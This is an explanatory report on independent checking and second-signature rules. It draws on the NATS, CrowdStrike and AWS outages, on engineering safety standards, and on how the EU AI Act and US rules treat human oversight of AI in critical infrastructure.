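Conventional software can share errors too, as three large failures show. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace shut down, along with its backup, about 20 seconds after it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software was looking for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan, and then accepted the code DVL. That code stood for Deauville, France, on the section of the route after the UK, but the software matched it to Devil's Lake, North Dakota, in the original plan, so the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace long before it entered.

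The software detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so the backup did not act as a second checker. NATS, the air traffic company, and its supplier Frequentis Comsoft told the review that the backup was mainly there for hardware failures.

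Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system typically handled 800 in a busy hour. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. NATS recorded no safety incidents as a direct result, so the shutdown served its main purpose. But one odd plan had blocked every other plan for about six hours. NATS argued that stopping was the safest choice because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected. The review panel thought the system should have had a better way to deal with such data, such as quarantining it.

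Tests in June 2024 showed that the 2018 version of the software would have sent the plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the rest. The supplier dropped that check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had never known it existed. The regulator did not audit the 2021 change because it considered significant safety risks unlikely. To keep such a check working, someone has to keep it in the list of requirements and test for it after every update.

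Separately written backup software might have helped. NATS uses such software for radio and radar, but gave cost as the main obstacle to using it more widely. The backup might also have failed where the original did, as often happened with Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. NATS had asked in its design document for a way to handle duplicate codes, but the supplier's programmers found the solution more complicated than expected and left it out. A second team could have had trouble with the same part.

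### A validator with the same wrong assumption

CrowdStrike's security software runs on Windows computers and regularly receives small configuration files that describe suspicious behaviour. A separate program, the Content Validator, checks each file before release. On 19 July 2024 it passed a file that made computers crash, which disrupted hospitals and airlines, among others. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

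CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A definition file stated that this type of configuration used 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The validator relied on the definition, so it had the same wrong count. Earlier tests had not exposed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software did not need to read the missing input. The new file required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and crashed Windows.

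The validator was a separate program that could stop a release, but it did not use independent evidence. It compared the file only with a description of the software, not with the software itself. Loading the file on a few ordinary Windows machines would very probably have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists three grounds for the release: a stress test in March, earlier files that had worked, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". None of the three involved testing a specific value in the last field.

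CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the affected computers that were online had already received it. The company now tests every new configuration and releases files in stages, so that a few machines receive each file before the rest. It also added a simple check to the software on customers' computers, which now measures the length of the list of inputs before reading from it. This check works even if the definition is wrong, because it counts the inputs actually present.

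### A check that had gone stale

In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025, a check gave the right answer, but too early. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the system behind a widely used database service in Northern Virginia. One program produces plans for the service's entries in the internet's address directory. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put those plans into effect. Each copy checks once, at the start, that its plan is newer than the one in force. On the night of 19 October, two copies got in each other's way:

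1. One Enactor checked its plan, began to apply it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan to every entry and started to delete old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the main entry and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, although it was now in force, and left the entry empty.

Programs could no longer find the database service. The automation could not repair the entry because the deletion had left the system in an inconsistent state, so engineers had to step in. They restored the directory after about two and a half hours, but other services that depended on it had problems until the following afternoon. AWS ran three Enactors so that the system would survive the loss of one, but the fault could not have occurred with a single Enactor.

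The usual remedy is to repeat the check when making the change and to run both as a single step that nothing can interrupt. AWS switched off this automation worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans before turning it back on.

Later that night, another automated check made the opposite mistake: it tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, classed healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Some customers lost capacity they needed until engineers disabled the automatic removal. AWS plans to limit how much capacity failed checks can remove, which is sensible for any automated check that can reject equipment faster than people can review the decisions.

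A second signature can become outdated in the same way. If the reliability engineer approves the outage on Tuesday afternoon and the inspector lowers a limit on Tuesday night, the approval still on file on Wednesday is based on the old limit. The control system should therefore repeat the check just before anyone opens the line.

### The line outage again

The grid company could add either a power-flow program or a second AI model to check its outage requests. The better choice depends on what kind of error a request contains.

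| Fault | Power-flow program using the control-room database | AI model that reads the request and the maintenance log |
|---|---|---|
| The operator did not simulate the loss of a remaining line | Catches it every time, if that failure is on its list | May notice the gap, but may get the arithmetic wrong |
| The log has a limit of 400 MW in a numeric field and the database still has 500 | Misses it, although a simple rule that compares the two records would catch it | Can catch it, at a rate the company has to measure |
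| The log mentions a hot joint only in a free-text note | Misses it | Can catch it, but may misread the note or match it to the wrong line |
| The inspector found the damage but recorded nothing | Misses it | Misses it |

An AI model given only the operator's file would do badly at detecting any of the faults in the table, except perhaps the missing simulation, no matter which provider the model came from.

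Suppose the operator misses ten faults in a year, five because they forgot to run a simulation and five because the relevant limit appeared only in a free-text note. The power-flow program would catch only the first five. A model that recognised four out of five such notes would catch four of the others. Using both would leave one fault, as long as the model only looked for notes and left the calculation to the program.

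The model could search the log for anything that might change a limit and copy the relevant sentence into the request. The power-flow program would then run with the lower figure, and if the outage failed the test, an engineer would read the sentence and decide. He could dismiss a false alarm in a minute because the original note would be in front of him. The simple rule that compares numeric limits should run as well, since it takes almost no effort and does not depend on the model.

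The two parts need different maintenance. Engineers can test the power-flow program against cases with known answers and reuse those cases for every later version. That practice might have saved the flight-plan test that disappeared in 2021. To test the model, the company would have to plant notes about damaged equipment in the log and count how many the model finds. It would have to repeat this whenever the provider changes the model, because the measured miss probability applies only to the version tested.

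## Engineering standards that require a separate checker

Engineers in several industries had to use separate checkers long before software could read a maintenance log. The standards differ in what the checker examines, who may check, what counts as independence and who remains responsible afterwards. Some apply to a single action, like opening the line on Wednesday, and others to a whole system that will influence thousands of decisions.

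### Functional safety: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as a program that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4 and set how reliable a function has to be. If a plant needs the function no more than once a year, SIL 1 requires it to fail fewer than 1 in 10 of those times. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 requires fewer than 1 failure in 10,000.

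Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that a SIL may also require engineers to add spare components even if their calculations show that the function is reliable enough, because the calculations may use optimistic failure rates. The standard also restricts how engineers specify, design and test the system, since a mistake in the specification can make it fail no matter how many reliable components it has.

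A separate assessor is one defence against such mistakes. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, distinguishes the assessor's work from auditing and validation. An audit checks whether people follow their safety procedures, without judging whether the system is safe. Validation shows that the finished system meets its requirements. A functional safety assessment also considers whether those requirements are complete and sufficient. For example, if the requirements said that grid software must take its line limits from the control room's database, validation would confirm that it did. An assessor should also find out how a new limit in the maintenance log reaches the database.

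The assessor has to be more independent when more is at stake. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the scale from the standard's current edition. An independent person may assess a SIL 1 system. SIL 2 requires at least an independent person, SIL 3 at least an independent department, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. For SIL 2 and SIL 3, the next level of independence may be more appropriate if the design is new or complex, or if the company has little experience with similar designs. Early work such as hazard analysis takes place before a SIL is set, so the choice of assessor depends on the possible harm, from minor injury to the deaths of very many people.

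An independent person in this sense takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work, and an independent organisation also has separate management and other resources. These terms don't always match a company's legal structure. Omron explains that a large company's own assessment unit may count as an independent organisation, while a small company may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person.

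This test is weaker than organisational independence as defined earlier, which also excludes anyone paid by the people seeking approval. Intertek (2026), a commercial testing company, offers to act as the independent organisation for systems at SIL 3 and above, so a client can meet the standard with an assessor it pays. The definitions also cover where assessors work but not where they get their information. An outside firm that read only the client's documents could be independent under the standard and still miss a fault that the documents left out.

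The assessors finish by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. A favourable assessment helps the owner of the hazardous equipment show that it took reasonable care, but does not transfer the owner's duty of care to the assessor. The 61508 Association notes that most developed countries impose severe penalties on owners who neglect this duty.

The process industry's version of the standard, IEC 61511, places assessments at five stages, from the first hazard analysis to later modifications. None of these assessments covers an individual operating decision. An assessor might examine the grid company's software before installation and again after a major update, but would not see the request for the Wednesday outage.

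The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current, and The 61508 Association expects the next one in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds a mandatory annex that sets separate minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The draft also clarifies how artificial intelligence fits within the standard's scope, though mainly by referring to guidance elsewhere.

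### Railways: Regulation 402/2013

European rail law has a similar assessor and also specifies what happens if the railway disagrees with the assessor's findings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies to technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway. It calls the company that wants to make the change the proposer. This might be a train operator, the company that runs the tracks or a manufacturer.

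Suppose the company that runs the tracks wants software to set routes that signallers now set by hand. The procedure has four steps:

1. The proposer decides whether the change is significant for safety, unless a national rule settles the question. It considers the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, whether it can monitor and reverse the change, and whether several recent changes add up to a significant one.
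2. If the change is significant, the proposer identifies the hazards and shows that it has controlled them. It may follow a recognised code of practice, compare the software with a similar system that is already acceptably safe, or estimate the risk explicitly.
3. An independent assessment body examines how the proposer managed the risks and what the results were, and then writes a report.
4. The proposer decides what to do about the report and declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

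If the proposer uses an explicit estimate, and a failure of the route-setting software could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the proposer can stop reducing that risk once it has shown that the failure will occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. No one can observe a rate that low in a trial, so the assessment body has to judge the proposer's argument for it. The assessment body is not allowed to tell the proposer which of the three methods in step 2 to use.

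The assessment body may be an outside firm, a unit inside the proposer's own company or even one individual. The proposer usually chooses it, but the body needs accreditation or official recognition. This means that a public authority vets the body, a step that IEC 61508 does not require. The body must also meet the independence requirements of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. That standard allows in-house inspectors, provided that the same people do not design and inspect the same item.

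The biggest gap is that the proposer decides, before any assessor is involved, whether its own change is significant. If it decides the change is not significant, it only has to document why, and no assessment body reviews that judgement at the time. A grid operator would have similar discretion if she could choose which of her outages the reliability engineer sees.

The proposer can also reject the assessor's conclusions, as long as it justifies and documents its disagreement. The report is not a second signature in the strict sense, because the change can go ahead without the assessor's agreement. It may still be useful for accountability, because if the route-setting software later failed in a way the assessor had warned about, an investigator would have both the warning and the company's written reasons for overriding it.

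Once one assessment body has reported on an accepted system, another may not challenge that report when assessing the same system for use under equivalent conditions. This spares manufacturers a new assessment in every country. But the first report may contain a mistake that a new assessment might have caught, and that mistake can then spread with the product. National safety authorities can demand further checks only if they can show a substantial safety risk. The regulation remains in force, with amendments from 2015, and the UK has kept its own version.

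### Nuclear plants: independent verification after Three Mile Island

US nuclear plants require a second check on things as small as the position of one valve. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, closed valves kept auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply of cooling water, from reaching the steam generators. In November 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-0737, its plan for improving safety after the accident. Item I.C.6 required plants to revise their procedures so that someone verified operating actions. A second qualified person has to check the work when staff take safety equipment out of service for maintenance or testing and when they put it back.

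Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984), two qualified people must independently confirm the state of the equipment, and each must initial or sign the record. One of them can sometimes do this from the control room. If a worker opens a valve by hand, for example, an operator can confirm it by seeing the flow begin on an instrument. The operator's evidence then does not come from the worker, so the rule can provide independent evidence as well as a second person.

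A functional test can replace the second person when equipment returns to service, but only if it proves that every valve and switch involved is in the right position. Running a pump in a closed test loop may not be enough, because the water never passes through the valves outside the loop.

Removing equipment from service needs the same care. In a position paper from its Atlanta office, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1984) described cases in which staff declared one of two redundant systems out of service and then mistakenly shut the valves of the other, leaving the plant with neither. A similar mistake happened at Turkey Point in Florida in April 1983, when one of three auxiliary feedwater pumps was already out for maintenance. An operator was supposed to confirm that the valves on some new steam lines were shut and tag them, but he tagged the old lines instead. Their valves were closed,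 so the other two pumps could not run either. The same operator noticed the mistake five days later, and one of the two reactors had been at full power.

For the line outage, this rule would require a second person to confirm that the crew had isolated the line with the worn insulators and not the one next to it. That person would check only whether the crew had carried out this one action correctly. They would not recalculate the load or question whether Wednesday was a good day for the outage.

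Independent verification usually comes after the action, which is too late for some steps. Connecting a temporary wire to the wrong terminal, for example, could shut down critical equipment at once. In concurrent dual verification, the operator and the verifier therefore each identify the component and agree on the action beforehand. The operator then carries it out while the verifier watches. This comes close to a second signature, although both people may still be following the same wrong instruction. Guidance from the US Department of Energy, DOE (1993), treats independent appraisals of the procedures and training as a separate task.

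The licence holder stays responsible after both people have signed. Licence holders for all operating reactors had to respond to item I.C.6 and commit to it, and the NRC confirmed the requirement by order at most plants. The NRC then took enforcement action against licence holders, for example after staff at the Dresden plant failed to close valves and left the containment unsealed for about a month when it was required to be sealed.

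The NRC issued the 1984 notice because errors had continued for more than two years at a rate it considered excessive. It attributed them to the way plants had applied the rule. Some had unclear definitions of "independent verification", and others checked the large valves but not the small ones that connect the instruments. At one plant, technicians calibrated a pressure instrument without a second check and left off a small pipe cap, so the reactor ran at full power with an open path from the containment to the outside air.

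The NRC concluded that proper verification could have prevented many of the events behind its enforcement actions. This is plausible, but the NRC based its judgement on cases that had already gone wrong and did not compare error rates before and after the rule. Some companies seemed to avoid such errors, but they also had better checklists and training, which may have contributed. Plants complained that verification took too long and showed a lack of confidence in operators. The NRC replied that "even the best operators will make an occasional error".

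### Structures: Category 3 checks and German checking engineers

Two steel box-girder bridges designed by the same British consulting firm collapsed during construction in 1970. The collapse at Milford Haven in Wales killed four people in June, and the collapse of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35 in October. The British government appointed a committee under the physicist Alec Merrison to examine how engineers designed and erected such bridges. The committee recommended that independent engineers check both the design and the method of erection, and British highway authorities based their technical approval procedure on that recommendation.

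That procedure is now in CG 300, part of the UK's design manual for roads and bridges. It divides structures into four categories, from 0 to 3. For the two simplest, another engineer from the design team may do the check. A Category 2 structure needs a separate checking team, which can belong to the same firm. A Category 3 structure needs a team from a different organisation, which the designer proposes and the authority approving the structure must accept. Category 3 includes unusual designs, difficult foundations and spans longer than 50 metres.

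A Category 3 team normally makes its own calculations from the drawings instead of going through the designer's arithmetic. This gives it technical independence and makes its work close to a blind check. The two teams still share a source of error, since both work to design criteria that the authority has already agreed. If those criteria understated the traffic load, two careful teams could agree on a bridge that was too weak.

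The designer and the checker each sign a certificate for their own work, and the designer remains responsible for the design even after the authority accepts it.

In Germany, the federal states review an engineer's qualifications and experience before recognising her as a *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, who may check structural calculations. The states base their rules on a common model, under which an engineer may not check a project that she or her staff worked on, for instance as designer or builder. She checks that the calculations prove completely and correctly that the structure will stand, and she monitors construction.

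In many German states the building authority commissions the checking engineer, while in others the client commissions the engineer for some buildings. The first arrangement makes the checker more organisationally independent because the client does not choose them. Official fee scales also make it harder for clients to shop around for a cheap and superficial check. The structural designer remains responsible for the calculations, and the building authority decides on the permit.

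Neither system covers the daily operation of a finished structure. The checking team approves a design for stated loads, and another body decides later whether an unusually heavy lorry may cross.

### Control-system security: dual approval

Security standards come closest to a literal second signature, because the system does not act until two people have approved. IEC 62443-3-3, published in 2013, sets security requirements for industrial control systems. Under enhancement 4 of its requirement SR 2.1, the control system must be able to require dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process, such as changing the set point of a critical process.

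This enhancement applies only at security level 4, the highest, which is meant to withstand skilled and highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. Even at that level, the standard requires only that the system support dual approval. The plant's operator decides which actions need it. The accompanying guidance advises against using it for emergency shutdowns, where waiting for a second person could lead to deaths.

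NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has a similar control called dual authorization, AC-3(2). The organisation chooses which commands need two people. The current revision, from 2020, describes the control as a way to reduce insider threats and suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. NIST's standard sets of controls do not include AC-3(2), even for high-impact systems, so an agency that wants it has to add it.

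Both controls are designed mainly to prevent misuse by one person. If someone stole the operator's password and tried to disconnect a line, the system would wait for a second authorised person, who would probably ask why. But neither control requires the second person to have other information or to repeat a calculation. Two operators who saw the same 96 per cent figure could both approve the Wednesday outage and satisfy the rule.

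Dual approval can also catch some honest mistakes, such as an extra zero in a set point. IEC 62443-3-3 recommends it for actions that require very high confidence that they are performed correctly. A separate NIST control for system changes, CM-5(4), goes further and calls for both people to have the skill to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. But this check still only compares the change with the approval and does not assess whether the approval was wise.

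In both standards, the organisation remains responsible for its system. NIST also describes the two people who approve a system change as accountable for it, even if neither helped decide that the change was needed.

### Approving a decision or a system

| Standard | What the checker examines | Who may check | Who stays responsible | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Whether a safety system achieves the required risk reduction | A person, department or organisation outside the work, depending on the SIL or possible harm | The equipment's owner | A system at one stage of its life |
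| Regulation 402/2013 | How the proposer controlled the risks of a significant change | An accredited or recognised body, in-house or external | The proposer | A change to the railway |
| NUREG-0737, item I.C.6 | Whether equipment is in the correct state | A second qualified person acting independently | The licence holder | A single action |
| UK Category 3 check | A structural design | A team from a separate organisation | The designer; the checker answers for its own certificate | A design |
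| German checking engineers | Structural calculations and construction | A state-recognised engineer with no other role in the project | The structural designer | A building |
| IEC 62443-3-3, SR 2.1 enhancement 4 | No test specified; a second person has to agree | Another authorised user | The plant's operator | A single action |
| NIST SP 800-53, AC-3(2) | No test specified; a second person has to agree | Another authorised individual | The organisation that runs the system | A single command or action |

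Only the nuclear and security rules apply to single operational decisions, and they don't require the second person to judge whether the decision is right. The functional safety, rail and structural standards do require the checker to judge substance, but only for a system, a change or a design. A grid company could comply with every standard in the table that applies to it and still have no one compare Wednesday's line limits with the maintenance log. To require that comparison, the company would have to write it into its own outage procedure.

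## What AI laws and guidance require for infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier AI systems, would not require the grid company to add that comparison either. Its second-signature rule covers only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, so an operator may open a transmission line on an AI system's advice without asking a second person.

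Some AI rules are binding law, and others are voluntary guidance. As with the engineering standards, some cover verifying a product, such as the outage software, and others cover approving a single action, such as opening the line on Wednesday.

### Is the outage software high-risk?

Most of the Act's safety duties apply only to high-risk systems. Point 2 of its Annex III, which SpringLex reproduces, lists as high-risk those AI systems meant as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and air traffic control, which are not on this list, have their own EU laws. Most of the AI Act's requirements will apply to them only when legislators and the European Commission add similar ones to those laws.

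The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

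Software used only for non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or convenience, does not qualify unless its failure would cause such a danger. The legislators explained that the old definition was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk.

The outage software might be high-risk on the second test, even if its provider argues that its purpose is to schedule maintenance. A missed overload could cut off power, which would endanger people who depend on electric medical equipment at home.

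However, the Act also has recitals, explanatory passages that help courts interpret it. One of them, in the copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Taken literally, this description covers a fire alarm in a data centre but, oddly, might exclude grid software because the grid can't run without it.

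In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) to explain which AI systems count as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But several of their infrastructure examples are similar to the outage software.

| AI system | Draft view | Main reason |
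|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | High-risk | It has a direct safety function |
| Monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Direct impact on road safety | It limits possible harm to people and vehicles |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several and does not act by itself |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | Not high-risk | It has no direct link to potential harm |

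By this reasoning, the outage software would probably not be high-risk, since it only makes recommendations. The argument about the warning tool is weak, though. The Commission notes that a false warning doesn't cause an outage, but a failure to warn is more dangerous, because automation bias makes operators less likely to notice the problem themselves. In the imbalance example, the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead people and affect grid stability, but still considers the link to harm too indirect.

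The draft also seems inconsistent on human review. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), its general principle is that human involvement cannot remove a system's high-risk status because it does not change the system's purpose. Yet the Commission's view of the warning tool depends partly on the fact that an operator decides how to respond to each warning. A provider would be unwise to assume that an operator's signature keeps its product off the high-risk list.

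The provider also could not avoid the high-risk rules by selling the forecast, the simulation and the recommendation as three products. Under the draft, AI systems, including linked AI agents, count as one system if they work together for a high-risk purpose. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use for infrastructure. A system that directly protects a network does more than the narrow, supportive tasks the exemption is meant for.

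The Commission may still change its examples. Its consultation closed on 23 June, before the new definition became law, and according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a final version is expected before the high-risk duties apply. If the examples stay, much of the advisory software in control rooms will fall outside the Act's rule on human oversight, so the Act would not require even one human reviewer for it.

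### One overseer can satisfy Article 14

If the outage software is high-risk after all, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

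Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. A system that switched lines by itself could comply if a person could monitor it, override it and stop it in time. The article also does not require a second overseer for infrastructure.

The operator in the line-outage example could have every power on this list and still approve the faulty request. She can override the software, but has no reason to when her screen shows 96 per cent. Article 14 does not require anyone to give her evidence from outside the system, such as the maintenance log. Being aware of automation bias might not help her much either, since Skitka's training on it did not clearly reduce omission errors.

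### Two people to confirm a face

The rule for remote biometric identification is much stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

A grid company that used cameras to check passers-by near a substation against a list of known saboteurs would therefore need two people to confirm a match, assuming it could lawfully use the system. One overseer could be enough if the company used a high-risk AI system to decide whether to disconnect the same substation.

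In a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators justified the biometric rule on the ground that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. A wrongly disconnected substation could harm many more people, so the severity of harm alone doesn't explain why infrastructure has no equivalent rule. Better explanations may be that a wrong match falls on an identifiable person and that some grid decisions leave no time to ask anyone. The legislators didn't explain the difference.

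Even the biometric rule allows a fairly weak second check. According to the recital, the two people can work for the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. The word "separately" suggests that each must examine the match, but the second person doesn't need different evidence. Two guards who compared the same blurred image with the same photograph could satisfy the rule and make the same mistake.

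### The provider assesses its own product

The provider of a high-risk infrastructure system under Annex III must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for these systems, a procedure that does not involve a notified body (an outside organisation officially designated to assess products). A company could therefore sell an AI safety component for a power grid without any outside assessment under the Act, whereas IEC 61508 requires an independent organisation to assess the most critical safety functions.

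The European Commission's *Recital 125* acknowledges that risky and complex AI systems need an adequate procedure for outside assessment. But it justifies limiting such assessments, "at least in an initial phase", by the current experience of professional certifiers and the different nature of the risks. This argument is about who is able to do the checking, so it weakens as certifiers learn. The Commission can require outside assessment of infrastructure systems without new legislation, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

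If an AI system is part of infrastructure equipment covered by certain other EU laws, such as pressure equipment, its provider instead follows the assessment procedure for that product, which can involve a notified body. The July 2026 amendments confirm that the product procedure prevails when the system also appears in Annex III. However, adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself make an outside assessment compulsory.

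A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The provider of an outage tool that continues to learn would therefore have some control over how much the tool could change before it needed a new assessment. But even an outside assessor would only verify the product and wouldn't approve outages.

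The European Commission's *Article 27* also exempts infrastructure, without giving a reason, from a separate duty on organisations that use high-risk AI. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how certain systems could affect fundamental rights before they first use them. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, and the organisation must notify a supervisory authority of the results. The grid company doesn't have to do either, so the authority has no opportunity under this article to notice that both of the company's reviewers use the same database.

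### Duties that start in December 2027

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which include those used in infrastructure. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that providers would use to comply were late, and the national authorities that would supervise them had not been set up on time. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

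Many systems may be exempt for longer, because the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. One unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If a provider lawfully sold its first copy of the outage software in November 2027, it could sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A privately owned grid company has no such deadline. Control rooms tend to keep software for years, so this exemption could matter more than the delay.

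### US reliability rules and the missing AI guidance

As of August 2026, no state utility commission in the United States had addressed the AI that utilities use in their operations, according to a legal briefing for power generators (Mondaq, 2026). Arizona's commission was the only one that had opened a formal inquiry into AI in the energy industry. It asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. The inquiry had produced no guidance by August, and its questions seem better suited to purchasing and planning tools than to a control-room decision about one line.

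Mandatory reliability standards apply to power companies whatever software they use. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them. The briefing leaves open whether a violation caused by an AI-driven decision would expose a company to the same enforcement as one caused by a person. But the standards bind the company, which can face substantial penalties even for an unintentional violation, so blaming the software would be a risky defence.

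When regulators set a penalty, they consider the company's compliance record and whether it reported the violation itself, cooperated and had a compliance programme. The engineer's notes on the Wednesday outage might help show that such a programme existed in practice. That gives the company an incentive to keep a second signature but does not require one.

NERC's cybersecurity standards come closer to regulating the software itself. They require companies to control access to important grid systems, manage changes to them and look for vulnerabilities. Compliance may be difficult if a supplier frequently updates an AI model. The standards don't require companies to check whether a recommendation uses the right line limit.

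Courts may fill some of the gap after an accident. The briefing lists possible claims against a power generator for negligent oversight, testing or validation, and against an AI supplier for a defective product. It advises generators to require human review of safety-critical decisions. A court could ask whether a careful company would have had a second check, even though no regulator required one.

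Federal policy on AI has shifted towards defence against attacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that had led agencies to impose safety and security requirements on AI in critical infrastructure. In June 2026 he ordered agencies to protect federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to set up a clearinghouse where infrastructure operators can get help with AI-related cybersecurity. Neither measure would protect the grid company from errors caused by its outdated database.

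### California's attempt to require approval

California came closest to a law on individual actions with SB 833, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. It covered AI and automated decision systems used to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 833*, 2025). Its central requirement would have been for human overseers to monitor these systems in real time and generally approve a proposed action before it took effect (BillTrack50, *CA SB833*, 2025). McNerney called this a commonsense safeguard (California State Senate, *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*).

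California's SB 833 would have required a first reviewer, which goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, but it would not have required a second. The bill applied only to state agencies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), so it would not have covered a privately owned grid company.

The bill faced little open opposition when it came to a vote. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records that the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 in June 2025 and an Assembly committee approved it by 15 to 0 in July. It then stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which examines the cost of bills. The last entry in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows that the committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which appears to have ended its progress. The entry gives no reason.

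McNerney had already introduced another bill, SB 1011, aimed at utilities. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reported in February that it would require human oversight when a utility uses AI in its electricity or gas network, with people involved in high-risk decisions. The bill would cover the grid company's operator, but it again requires human involvement rather than a separate checker.

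California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both of September 2026, instead cover independent verifiers and auditors of AI. An early version of SB 813, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, proposed civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified it. That proposal doesn't establish what the final law says, but it illustrates a risk of relying on product verification. A certificate issued in January could have blocked claims over an outage the software caused in June, even though the certifier would never have seen the request or the maintenance log.

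Independent verification can still be useful to a grid company. A verifier could plant outdated limits in test data and measure how often the outage software misses them, and few customers could do this as well as a verifier. But verifying the software or auditing its maker does not count as approving the Wednesday outage, so the grid company would still need someone to approve it.

### Guidance on when to ask a person

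The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners are guidance for people who run industrial equipment. They call for human oversight of AI and for fail-safes, so that a faulty model can't make a physical process dangerous unchecked. They don't call for a second approver. A company that follows them would keep its operator in charge of the outage, but might still give her and the engineer the same database.

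Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. For the outage, an agent could gather the forecast, run the simulations and draft the request on its own, then stop for approval before anyone opens the line. The framework is voluntary, and one person can give the approval at a checkpoint. It helps a company decide where to require a signature, but the company still has to decide whether one is enough and what the signer should examine.

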